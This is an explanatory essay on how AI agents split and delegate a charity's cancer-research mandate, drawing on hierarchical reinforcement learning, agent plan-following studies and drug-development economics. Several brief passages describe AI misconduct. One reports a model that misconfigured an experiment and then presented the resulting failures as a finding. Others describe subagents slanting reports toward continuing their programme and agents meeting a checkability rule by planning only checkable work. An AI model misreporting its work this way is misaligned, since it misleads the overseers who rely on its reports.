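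In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), the programmer instead specifies when each subtask ends and how desirable each possible ending is, and the agent learns for itself how to reach the better ones.

MAXQ also splits the value of the whole task among its parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here, i is the parent task, s is the current situation and a is the subtask the agent chooses next. V is the reward the agent expects while it does the subtask, and C is the reward it expects for completing the parent task afterwards. The agent can keep splitting V in the same way until it reaches single actions.

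Dietterich's example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. Each action costs 1 point, and delivering the passenger earns 20. Suppose the taxi has to drive one square, pick up the passenger, drive seven squares and drop the passenger off. That takes ten actions, so the trip is worth 20 − 10 = 10 points. MAXQ divides the total like this:

| Part of the trip | Value |
|---|---|
| Drive one square north | −1 |
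| Finish driving to the passenger after that move | 0 |
| Pick up the passenger | −1 |
| Deliver the passenger (20 − 8) | 12 |
| **Total** | **10** |

Collecting the passenger is worth −2 on its own, but the agent should do it because it makes the delivery possible. For the same reason, the charity shouldn't drop a safety review just because the review itself helps no patients.

The agent can learn once how to drive to a location and use that skill for both halves of the trip. It can also ignore the passenger's destination until the passenger is in the taxi. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than an ordinary, undivided method when each subtask could ignore irrelevant facts. When subtasks couldn't ignore those facts, MAXQ did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse.

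### When every part is optimal but the whole is not

Solving a subtask without considering the rest of the plan can also lead to bad choices. Dietterich describes a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room, in as few moves as possible. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts three moves from the upper door and one from the lower. If its first subtask is just to leave the room, it takes the lower door and needs 1 + 6 = 7 moves in total. The upper door would have taken 3 + 2 = 5.

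The robot's policy is *recursively optimal*, because each subtask has the best policy for its own objective, given the policies of the subtasks below it. But it isn't *hierarchically optimal*, because another policy that fits the same hierarchy would earn more total reward.

The charity could lose a lot of money in this way. Suppose one team prepares a drug for trial and another runs the trial, and that the two candidate drugs would help patients equally:

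| Candidate | Laboratory work | Trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion | £100,000 | £900,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Tablet | £200,000 | £300,000 | £500,000 |

If the laboratory team's task is to get a drug ready for trial as cheaply as possible, it will choose the infusion. The trial team will then run the cheapest trial it can, which still costs £900,000 because patients have to come to hospital for every dose. Both teams will have done what the agent asked, but the charity will have paid twice as much as necessary.

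The agent can fix this by including later costs when it judges a subtask's result. In the robot example, the programmer would value the upper door at −2 and the lower one at −6, and the robot would choose the better door. MAXQ calls these values *pseudo-rewards*. The charity's agent would tell the laboratory team to add £900,000 to the cost of the infusion and £300,000 to the cost of the tablet. The team would then choose the tablet without needing to know how trials work.

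These values can be hard to guess in advance. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them after solving the whole problem. It eventually reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated work can take as long as solving the problem without splitting it. The agent could do a simpler version with less work by asking the trial team for a rough estimate before the laboratory team chooses. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ can also achieve hierarchical optimality where it matters if the programmer gives a subtask relevant information about its context. For example, the agent could tell the laboratory team that most patients live far from a hospital.

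The best policy a hierarchy allows may not be the best one overall. Suppose a third drug already has published laboratory data and could go straight to a £300,000 trial. If every plan has to start with new laboratory work, the agent will never consider skipping that work.

A badly defined ending can also keep an agent busy forever. In a variation on the two rooms, Dietterich lets the robot move back to the first room and counts leaving the second room as a way to end the second subtask. From most positions, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back and forth endlessly, completing a subtask each time. The charity's teams could get stuck in the same way if the laboratory team finishes by sending a drug to the trial team and the trial team can finish by asking for more data. Both teams could report steady progress without the drug advancing. Dietterich's solution is to give a large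 penalty, such as −100, to endings that stop a subtask without achieving its goal.

### What carries over to a broad mandate

All of these approaches assume that someone has provided the goal and a way to tell whether the agent has reached it. The taxi earns 20 points when it delivers the passenger, and nobody has to judge whether the delivery was worthwhile. A programmer also designs Dietterich's hierarchy of subtasks, and people write the methods that HTN planners use. A method for "help patients with neglected cancers" would be only somebody's theory of how to help them. An HTN planner would apply the method without testing that theory, so a separate check is needed to see whether achieving the subgoals would achieve the goal.

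The methods fit some parts of the charity's work well. Erol and colleagues give manufacturing as an example where tasks expand only to a limited depth, since a factory makes components and then assembles them. Running a trial is similar. People know the steps, most have a fixed order, and it is usually clear when each is complete. An agent could plan a trial much as an HTN planner would, with cost limits and a list of approved methods.

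Discovering a drug is less predictable, because a laboratory can carry out every step correctly and still find nothing. The agent should treat each method as a bet, check the results as they arrive and be ready to change the plan. Language-model planners seem to benefit from this too, since one round of replanning substantially improved the success of the web agents tested by Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*

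Dividing the mandate is the hardest part to plan this way. The robot can learn what each door is worth by walking through it and counting its moves. The charity's agent can measure what a trial costs and how many patients respond, but it has to ask the trustees how to weigh helping some patients against helping others. If the trustees change their minds, the agent may have to reconsider subgoals it has already planned perfectly.

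## How language-model agents split and hand out work

An HTN planner can split a task only in ways that somebody has written down. A language model can propose its own subgoals, so the charity could type "find new treatments for cancer" and have a plausible plan within minutes. Carrying out the plan is harder. Developers have tried several designs, which differ in when the agent splits the goal and in what the planning and acting levels pass to each other.

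### Four designs

The simplest agent has no explicit plan. It takes an action, looks at the result and chooses the next action, a loop that researchers call *ReAct*. Four common designs add structure:

| Design | When the agent splits the goal | What goes down | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in advance | Once, before any work | The full list of steps | Whether each step is finished |
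| Split on failure | When a step proves too hard | One step at a time | Success, or a failure that triggers a split |
| Revised tree | Throughout the work | The subgoals that look most useful now | Observations that change the tree |
| Orchestrator and subagents | At the start, and again if results call for it | A written brief for each part | A report on each part |

A plan written in advance is easy to supervise, because the trustees can read all of it before the agent spends anything. But the agent may be unable to use what it learns along the way. Suppose the plan is to review the old heart drug's safety and then order a supply. If the review finds that the drug is dangerous after chemotherapy, an agent that just follows the plan will order it anyway. Some designs avoid this by having the agent revise the rest of the plan after each step.

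An agent that splits a task only after failing at it avoids planning details it doesn't need. A study of web agents by Aghzal and colleagues supports this approach. When models split a subgoal into smaller ones, about 70% of the splits let the agent do something it couldn't do before, but splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make it harder to carry out.

However, the agent has to notice that it has failed. If it answers "find new treatments for cancer" with a forty-page report, nothing has obviously gone wrong, so it may never split the goal, even though it badly needs splitting. Some failures, such as a failed clinical trial, are also too expensive to use as the signal to split.

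SelfGoal is a method that keeps a tree of subgoals and revises it during the work. The charity's agent could start such a tree with one branch for each rare cancer, then add "collect tissue samples" under the bone tumour when it finds out how few patients there are. The risk is that the agent drifts from the original goal. Collecting samples might lead to "persuade hospitals to share records" and then to "build a shared database". Each subgoal serves the one above it, but the agent is now writing software, which the charity may not want to pay for.

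An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task and hands out the parts to other agents, called *subagents*. In 2025, Anthropic described a research system whose subagents work in parallel. If ten literature reviews take three hours each, ten parallel subagents can finish them in three hours instead of thirty, though the orchestrator still has to combine the results.

When the orchestrator briefs a subagent, it may leave out information it has, such as the charity's refusal to fund animal experiments. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where a large gap in experience or rank stops people from communicating well. A capable orchestrator may assume that a subagent knows more than it does, and a subagent trained to follow instructions may not object to a bad request. In a long chain, a small misreading can then pass from one agent to the next. Tomašev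 and colleagues argue that agents should be able to question a request that breaks no rule but is unclear in its context.

Information can also get lost when subagents report back. A subagent that reads sixty trials and returns one page has to leave out nearly everything. It might report that a drug "showed no benefit" without mentioning that the trial used a quarter of the usual dose, and the orchestrator would rule out the drug. Links between parts are especially easy to lose. Greka's team found that one kind of cargo receptor was involved in both a kidney disease and forms of blindness. Two subagents reviewing those diseases separately might each leave the receptor out as a minor detail, and the orchestrator would miss the connection. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by asking every subagent to list its doubts, the mechanisms it came across and anything it didn't check.

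### Whether agents follow their own plans

An agent can also lose the plan itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). They compared three arrangements:

- The agent worked in a plain ReAct loop with no declared plan.
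- The agent wrote a plan and then worked in the same loop, with the plan in front of it.
- The agent chose a type of plan, and a separate program made it work in that way. For example, if it chose a hierarchical plan, an orchestrator split the task, gave the parts to workers and combined their results.

In the second arrangement, nothing forced the agent to follow its plan. A rule-based checker counted the plan as kept if the agent carried out all the steps that could be scored, in order, even with other actions in between. These are the shares of runs in which agents kept to their plans:

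| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The study's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software repairs. Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

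The checker is fairly rough. Oota and colleagues compared its judgments on 100 runs with those of two people, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The checker's agreement was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.35. A longer plan also gives the checker more chances to miss a matching step, which may explain some of the drop.

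Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, since a good agent should skip a step that turns out to be useless. So it also matters how often the agents succeeded. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan, not enforced | Orchestrator and workers | Several plans tried, best result kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 84% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 44% | 40% |
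| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Mind2Web | 6% | 4% | 4% | 6% |

Writing a plan made little difference by itself. Working through an orchestrator helped a great deal on the ALFWorld household tasks and somewhat on software repairs and WebArena, but not on Mind2Web. The agent in the last column has an unfair advantage because it gets several attempts at each task. Oota and colleagues therefore gave the agent with no plan three attempts and had the same judge choose among them. Trying several plans still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 points higher on WebArena. The charity can't run three cancer programmes and keep the best one, so the orchestrator's results are a better guide for it.

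The ALFWorld results also show that the number of completed steps is a poor measure of progress. When DeepSeek's agents revised the plan after each step, they carried out every step they had declared but succeeded on 63% of tasks. With an orchestrator, they finished the whole plan on 37% of tasks but succeeded on 84%, so at least 47% of tasks succeeded with part of the plan unfinished. If the charity's agent reports that it has completed 18 of 20 steps, the trustees should ask how patients have benefited.

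A language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task, but the scores barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). With DeepSeek, plans revised step by step had the highest average score, 2.84, but succeeded far less often than when the agent tried several plans, which averaged 2.53. Most plans scored well, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and a stronger judge might have predicted success better.

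The models weren't good at choosing a type of plan either. Oota and colleagues found that the models' choices did no better than the same mix of types shuffled among the tasks. Showing a model a few examples raised its success rate by up to 16 points on ALFWorld, but by much less elsewhere. The charity would do better to try two designs on a small piece of work, such as reviewing one drug, than to let the agent pick one for the whole programme.

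### When the plan is good but the work isn't

An agent can fail because its plan was bad or because it carried out a good plan badly. Aghzal and colleagues separated the two causes by giving agents plans based on steps that people had marked as essential. They used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. Even with these plans, GPT-5-nano succeeded on 36% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17%.

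Most of the trouble came from individual actions. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When it went directly to a web address, the page didn't exist about a third of the time. One in six actions took it outside the website it was supposed to use.

The model's own plans were also too detailed. On average, they had 5.5 subgoals and took 11.9 actions to carry out, compared with 3.0 subgoals and 7.1 actions for the human plans. They left out only 4% of the human steps, but 29% of their steps matched nothing in the human plans. Plans in PDDL, a formal language for stating what must be true before and after each action, were shorter and worked nearly as well as the human plans. After the agent had explored a website and replanned, its plans looked less like the human ones but worked better, so resemblance to a human plan isn't a reliable measure of quality.

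All three models were small and cheap, and much stronger ones are now available, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well today's best agents perform. GPT-5-nano also judged the results, including its own. The method is still useful, though. The charity could ask a cancer specialist to write a plan for one tumour and have the agent carry it out. If the agent does badly even with the specialist's plan, improving its ability to plan won't be enough.

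### Research with no answer key

The household, website and software tasks all have a known result to aim for. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work closer to the charity's problem by giving them its own staff's tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks given to six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it uses for employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

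Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. Epoch removed a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try, so the average leaves out that success.

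The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its set-up.

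A mistake like this is especially dangerous in a chain of agents. If a subagent orders a lab test at too low a dose and reports that the drug doesn't work, an orchestrator that sees only the report has no reason to doubt it. The orchestrator should ask for the set-up and the number of failed runs along with the conclusion.

Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

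Much of an orchestrator's work also needs judgement. It could settle for the first split it thinks of, perhaps by organ, when a split by mutation would be better. It has to pick out the important findings when it combines ten reports into advice on what to fund. It might prefer its own split to a better one from a specialist, so it shouldn't be the only judge between them. Epoch's evidence comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, and Hong tested models on whole pieces of work without measuring how well they divided it.

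### Comparing several splits

One way to avoid settling for the first split is to require several. In the framework proposed by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an agent describes each task by attributes such as its complexity, cost, duration and uncertainty. Five others are particularly useful for deciding who should do the work. For three of the charity's tasks, they might look like this:

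| Attribute | Review a drug's published safety data | Treat 20 patients | Rank the neglected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality (how bad a failure would be) | Medium | High | High |
| Verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) | High | High, but slow | Low |
| Reversibility | High | Low | High until money is spent |
| Contextuality (how much background it needs) | Low | High | High |
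| Subjectivity | Low | Low | High |
| **Who might do it** | A subagent | A hospital | The trustees, with advice from the agent |

The agent then drafts several splits. For each, it looks for people or agents who could do the parts and gets estimates of the chance of success, the cost and the time. Suppose the charity's agent comes up with these figures, which are invented:

| Split | Chance of a usable treatment | Cost | Time |
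|---|---|---|---|
| By organ | 30% | £600,000 | 3 years |
| By mutation | 40% | £900,000 | 3 years |
| By type of work | 28% | £700,000 | 4 years |

The agent can reject the split by type of work, because splitting by organ is better on all three measures. The remaining two options are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other option on the list is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Choosing between them depends on whether ten more percentage points are worth £300,000, so the agent should ask the trustees.

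Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the agent keep the unused splits in case circumstances change. If the laboratory that tests for mutations closes, the agent can return to the split by organ without starting again. But it should consider what it would lose by switching, including work it would have to throw away. They also warn that a task could keep passing back and forth between workers who are barely qualified for it, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees to prevent this.

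The comparison depends on accurate estimates. Oota and colleagues found that a model's opinion of a plan was a poor guide to whether it would succeed, so an unsupported estimate of "40%" from the orchestrator deserves little trust. Testing one small part of each split for a few weeks would give better estimates. The drafts also have to differ substantially, since three ways of dividing cancer by organ would give the trustees little choice.

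After choosing a split, the agent writes a specification for each part, covering the worker's role, the resources it may use, how often it should report and what proof of ability it needs. Agents further down the chain should have less authority, so a subagent reviewing papers shouldn't be able to sign contracts.

### Splitting until someone can check each part

The framework's strictest rule is *contract-first decomposition*. An agent may hand out a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent must keep splitting the task until each part can be checked with an available test.

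The rule works well for much of the charity's research. "Assess the heart drug" has no clear test, so the agent could replace it with three tasks: list every published trial, put the doses and side effects in a table, and have a second subagent recheck a sample of the entries. If the table has the wrong dose for one trial, someone can find and correct the error before it affects the rest of the work.

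Splitting some tasks into checkable parts leaves out the judgement they need. Suppose the charity wants to know which side effects patients would accept in return for a longer life. The agent could split this into interviewing 30 patients, transcribing the interviews and counting how often each side effect comes up, all of which can be checked. But nausea might come up most often because it is common, while the patients fear losing their memory far more. The agent could then pass every check without learning which side effects patients would accept.

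The rule could also affect which plans the agent considers. Suppose it scores two plans by their value to the charity and by how much of that value it can verify:

| Plan | Value to the charity | Value the agent can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Test 500 approved drugs on tumour cells | 5 | 5 |
| Ask patients what they would accept, then test the three most suitable drugs | 8 | 3 |

An agent that chooses plans by their verified results will pick the 500 drugs, even though the other plan is worth more. Tomašev and colleagues don't suggest choosing this way. They want the agent to balance many aims, and they recognise that people may have to define success for subjective tasks. But if the agent is allowed to hand out only checkable work, it can easily comply by planning only checkable work.

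Finer splitting also creates more places where a mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose that 5% of the parts that pass their checks are still wrong, and that these errors are independent. With five parts, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. With twenty parts, it is about 64%. The finer split is safer only if its checks are good enough that fewer than about 1.3% of the parts that pass are wrong. This is plausible for code with good tests, but less so for summaries of medical papers.

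The simplest reply is to give the subjective parts to a person. Tomašev and colleagues already have the agent mark some parts of the plan for people. The trustees could read ten of the patient interviews themselves and decide which treatments to pursue. Their decision would be the result, so the agent would need to verify only that they had made it.

This works if the agent doesn't ask too often. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests may start approving them without thinking. A person also needs to understand the work well enough to judge it, which isn't always possible with long technical tasks. The trustees should therefore keep the few decisions that determine who benefits, and leave most routine checks to specialists and software.

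When work is hard to judge by its result, the agent can check how the worker did it. It could confirm that a subagent searched the right databases, read the papers it cites and looked for evidence against its conclusion. This wouldn't prove the conclusion right, but it would catch careless work. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result.

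The rule would be better if it governed only who does a task, not whether the task belongs in the plan. The framework partly supports this reading, since it allows tasks that are hard to verify if the worker is highly trusted or closely supervised. That allowance is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on handing out anything that lacks a precise test. The charity's agent could keep "learn what patients would accept" in the plan, mark it as unverified and give it to an experienced nurse, so that the trustees know which part of the plan depends on trust.

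The framework is a proposal, so nobody yet knows how often these problems would arise in practice. To find out, researchers could give two groups of agents the same broad mandates and have only one group follow the rule. The people who set the mandates could then say which plans left out something they cared about.

### When an agent shouldn't split

Handing out work takes time, because the orchestrator has to write a brief, check the result and combine it with the rest of the work. Suppose a subagent would save the orchestrator 20 minutes of reading, but the brief takes 5 minutes, the check 10 and the combining 10. The orchestrator would lose 5 minutes by delegating. Tomašev and colleagues call the point below which delegation isn't worthwhile a "complexity floor". Short, predictable and unimportant tasks, such as looking up the price of a drug, usually fall below it.

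A longer task can also be better left whole if its parts depend closely on each other, as the laboratory work and the trial for the bone tumour do. If a different subagent handled each, they would have to keep exchanging findings, and some would get lost. One agent with all the results could notice that a strange laboratory reading explains a patient's side effect.

The agent should also avoid splitting a task it can already do reliably. Aghzal and colleagues found that splitting compact subgoals could make them harder to achieve. Oota and colleagues found that the designs performed similarly on short tasks and differed mainly on long ones. If a task takes little effort and can be undone, the agent can try it whole first and split it only if that fails.

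Finally, the agent shouldn't hand out work that depends on a choice the charity hasn't made. If it sends ten subagents to work on common cancers and the trustees then choose rare ones, it will have to throw away most of the work.

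## Dividing effort among the parts: lessons from drug discovery

After the trustees have said whom they want to help, the agent has to decide how much money each part of the plan should get. Drug companies face a similar decision. A company that wants to treat lung disease runs many separate programmes, expects most of them to fail, and regularly chooses which to keep funding. Its methods suit much of the charity's work, but they depend on somebody having already decided what a success is worth.

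### Writing down what a useful drug must do

A programme often starts with a *target product profile*, a short document that sets out what a drug has to do to be worth developing. It usually gives a minimum and an ideal for each feature. For the charity's bone tumour, it might look like this:

| Feature | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults whose tumour has come back after surgery | Children too |
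| Benefit | Tumours shrink in 6 of 20 patients | Tumours shrink in 10 of 20 patients |
| Side effects | No worse than chemotherapy | Patients can work or go to school |
| Treatment | A monthly infusion in hospital | A daily tablet at home |

The agent should agree on this profile with the charity before the trial starts. If tumours shrink in only three patients, people who have worked on the drug for two years can easily find reasons to call it a success. That is harder if everyone has already agreed that the minimum is six.

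Nobody could fill in this table for "cancer" as a whole, because the patients and the benefit would differ from one treatment to the next. If a goal needs several profiles, it is probably a bundle of different problems, and each profile can become its own programme.

### Deciding when to stop

In the *preclinical* stage, researchers test a drug in cells and animals. They then check its safety in a small number of people (*Phase I*), look for signs that it works in patients (*Phase II*), and test it in a much larger group (*Phase III*). A regulator then decides whether to approve it. Between stages, the company usually holds a *stage gate*, a meeting where it compares the results with the profile and decides whether to continue.

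*Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* sets out a scoring method for these meetings. Reviewers score five kinds of evidence 0, 1 or 2, weighted 25, 15, 20, 25 and 15. The total is the sum of (score ÷ 2) × weight, so the maximum is 100. A programme with 75 or more goes ahead, one with 60 to 74 goes ahead with conditions, and one below 60 stops for rework.

The method has "hard stops", meaning that a zero on any of three kinds of evidence stops the programme at that stage, whatever its total. Without them, a programme with a zero on evidence worth 25 points and full marks on the other four kinds would total 75, which is enough to go ahead. The charity's agent needs hard stops too. If only eight people in the country have the tumour and could join a trial, a 20-patient trial is impossible there, however good the laboratory results are.

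Stopping is also difficult because people want to keep their jobs. Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012) point out in *Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques* that a small company's staff depend on its one or two drugs, so they tend to keep working on them until the money runs out. A subagent whose only task is to advance one drug may also write reports that favour continuing, even though it has no salary to protect. Someone else should decide at the gate whether to continue, using stopping rules that the charity approved at the start.

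### Failing early

Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, built a cost model of drug development from industry data. These are its figures for the stages that involve people:

| Stage | Chance of passing | Cost per drug | Drugs that must enter for one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 54% | $15 million | 8.6 |
| Phase II | 34% | $40 million | 4.6 |
| Phase III | 70% | $150 million | 1.6 |
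| Regulator's review | 91% | $40 million | 1.1 |

Multiplying the four chances gives about 12%, so companies have to start more than eight Phase I programmes for each approved drug. Paul and colleagues recommended a "quick win, fast fail" approach, in which companies test in small early studies whether a drug works before paying for the large trials.

The table shows why this could save money. Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase II, 34 go on to Phase III, and about ten of those fail. If better Phase II studies caught five of the ten, companies would avoid five Phase III trials and save $750 million. They could therefore spend up to $7.5 million more on each of the 100 Phase II studies without losing money.

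McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* describes how companies often start two-year studies of whether a drug causes cancer before they know whether it works, and waste the money if it doesn't. Chorus, a unit at the drug company Eli Lilly, instead did only the work that would show whether a drug was likely to fail.

If the agent's checks are independent and each can end the project, it should run them in order of cost divided by the chance of ending the project, lowest first. Suppose a pharmacist's review of the heart drug costs £1,000 and has a 20% chance of ruling it out, while a test on tumour cells costs £40,000 and has a 60% chance. The ratios are £5,000 and about £67,000, so the review should come first. The expected cost is then £33,000, compared with £40,400 in the other order.

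Cheap tests can also reject good drugs. If a test wrongly rejects 40% of the drugs that would have worked, a candidate's 5% chance of success falls to 3%. The charity would have to start with two-thirds more candidates to expect the same number of successes, so failing early pays only if the test saves enough money to fund the extra candidates.

### Putting a value on a programme

Companies compare programmes by *risk-adjusted net present value*, which combines the possible profit, the chance of getting it and the cost. Money that arrives later counts for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, for example, £110 next year is worth £100 today. Lo (2021), in *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, gives the simplest version of the formula:

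Expected net present value = present value of profits × probability of success − costs

Lo gives the example of a typical cancer drug that costs $200 million to develop and has a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, it is worth $12.3 billion ten years later, or about $4.7 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Its expected value after costs is therefore about $37 million, even though the investor has a 95% chance of losing everything.

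The simple formula ignores the option to stop partway. Cho, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Health of Nations Fund*, include it by working backwards from approval:

V<sub>x</sub> = max{p · V<sub>x+1</sub> / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> − C, 0}

V<sub>x</sub> is the value of the programme at stage x, p is the chance of passing that stage, t is how many years the stage takes, C is its cost and r is the discount rate. The formula includes zero because a company can abandon a programme that is no longer worth its cost.

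Suppose an approved drug would be worth £10 million to the charity. A small trial costs £400,000, takes one year and has a 30% chance of success. If it succeeds, a large trial costs £3 million, takes two years and has a 60% chance of success. At a 10% discount rate, the programme is worth 0.6 × 10 / 1.21 − 3, or about £1.96 million, just before the large trial. Before the small trial, it is worth 0.3 × 1.96 / 1.1 − 0.4, or about £0.13 million, so it is only just worth starting.

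If the charity had to commit at the start to paying for both trials, regardless of the first trial's results, the programme would lose about £1.8 million on average. So the agent should avoid contracts that commit the charity to later stages, even if the laboratory offers a discount for signing early.

### How often drugs succeed

These calculations depend heavily on the chance of success, and published figures differ. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) cites an industry estimate, based on data from 2011 to 2020, that 7.9% of drugs entering Phase I win approval. Greka puts the figure at 13%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that cancer drugs have a less than 5% chance of getting through all three phases.

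To have at least an even chance of an approval, the charity would need five independent programmes if each has a 13% chance, nine at 7.9%, and 14 at 5%. The agent should look for an approval rate that matches the type of cancer and drug in its plan, and check whether the plan still makes sense if the true rate is half as high.

Drugs that companies discovered with AI have so far done well in Phase I trials, but not clearly better than other drugs in Phase II. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a survey by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I (about 87%) and 4 of 10 in Phase II (40%). With only ten drugs, the true Phase II rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%.

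*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule itself, for example whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that pass these tests. Phase II tests the idea behind the drug, that blocking a particular protein will help patients, so even a perfectly designed molecule fails if it blocks the wrong protein.

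But the Phase I results may make AI look better than it is. Many of the drugs act on biology that researchers already understood well, so safety problems were less likely from the start. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" in different ways, and that many of the results come from the companies themselves.

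No AI-discovered drug had completed Phase III by mid-2025, according to OpenAI. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial. For now, the charity's agent could reasonably expect AI to help it find a better molecule, but it shouldn't consider a theory about the tumour more likely to be right just because AI proposed it.

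### AstraZeneca's five questions

Companies can also try to raise the success rate by choosing programmes more carefully. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and proposed a "5R" framework. Before it advances a drug, the company asks whether it has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The company also tried to build a culture that rewards people for finding out the truth about a drug, even if it then fails.

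AstraZeneca reported that 4% of its candidate drugs got from nomination to the end of Phase III in 2005–2010, and 19% in 2012–2016. That increase cuts the number of candidates needed for each success from 25 to about five.

This is a before-and-after comparison by the company itself, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the framework. *The endless frontier?* found, in data on more than 50,000 projects, that failure rates fell across the industry at every clinical stage in the years to 2017. AstraZeneca also changed many things at once. *Six decades of evidence* lists its methods for choosing targets, selecting patients and assessing safety, among others. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the results cover well-established targets, so the framework may help less with new biology.

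The questions take little effort to ask, though, and the charity's agent could use the first four unchanged. It should replace "commercial potential" with a question about whether the drug would help the people the trustees chose. A neglected cancer would often fail AstraZeneca's version because treating it has little commercial potential, which is also why the charity wants to fund it.

### Several attempts at one goal

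If a drug has a 5% chance of success, the obvious response is to try several. With ten independent programmes, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If the ten are perfectly correlated, so that all succeed or all fail, the chance is still 5%.

Most real programmes fall somewhere in between. Suppose ten drugs rest on the same theory of the tumour and can work only if the theory is right. In every row of this table, each drug has a 5% chance of success:

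| How the ten drugs relate | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent | 40% |
| One theory with a 50% chance of being right, and each drug then has a 10% chance | 33% |
| Two independent theories with five drugs each; each theory has a 10% chance, and each drug then has a 50% chance | 18% |
| One theory with a 10% chance, and each drug then has a 50% chance | 10% |
| Perfectly correlated | 5% |

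In the fourth row, even a thousand more drugs couldn't raise the chance of success above 10%, because the theory behind them has only a 10% chance of being right. Moving half the drugs to a second theory nearly doubles the chance of success. So before adding another candidate, the agent should ask what single discovery would make all its current candidates fail.

Lo quotes a drug executive who compares the industry to young children playing football, who all crowd around the ball. There are good scientific reasons to follow a promising idea, but if ten companies follow the same one, they may all fail together. For example, *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that the AI drug company Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of the same kind had limited effect.

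Correlation doesn't change the average number of successes. Ten drugs that each have a 5% chance of success produce 0.5 successes on average, however closely related they are. If the charity wants one approved drug, it should care a lot about correlation, since a second success adds little. If it wants to help as many patients as possible, correlation makes the result less predictable without lowering the average. The agent can't decide how much to diversify until it knows which of these goals the trustees have.

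### The megafund proposal

Fernandez and colleagues took this reasoning much further and proposed a "megafund" that would pay for many cancer programmes at once. A single drug is too risky for most investors, but a fund with 150 independent programmes, costing $30 billion in total, would have a 99.95% chance of at least one success. The fund could then raise much of its money by selling bonds to pension funds and insurers, which have far more to invest than the venture capitalists who usually back new drugs.

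They simulated two smaller funds using data on 733 cancer drugs. The first spent $5 billion on 200 drugs in the preclinical stage or Phase I, and about half reached Phase II. The second spent $15 billion on 100 drugs in Phase II, and just under eight won approval within seven and a half years. Shareholders earned an average of 8.9% a year from the first fund and 11.4% from the second, and the safest bonds paid out in full 99.9% of the time.

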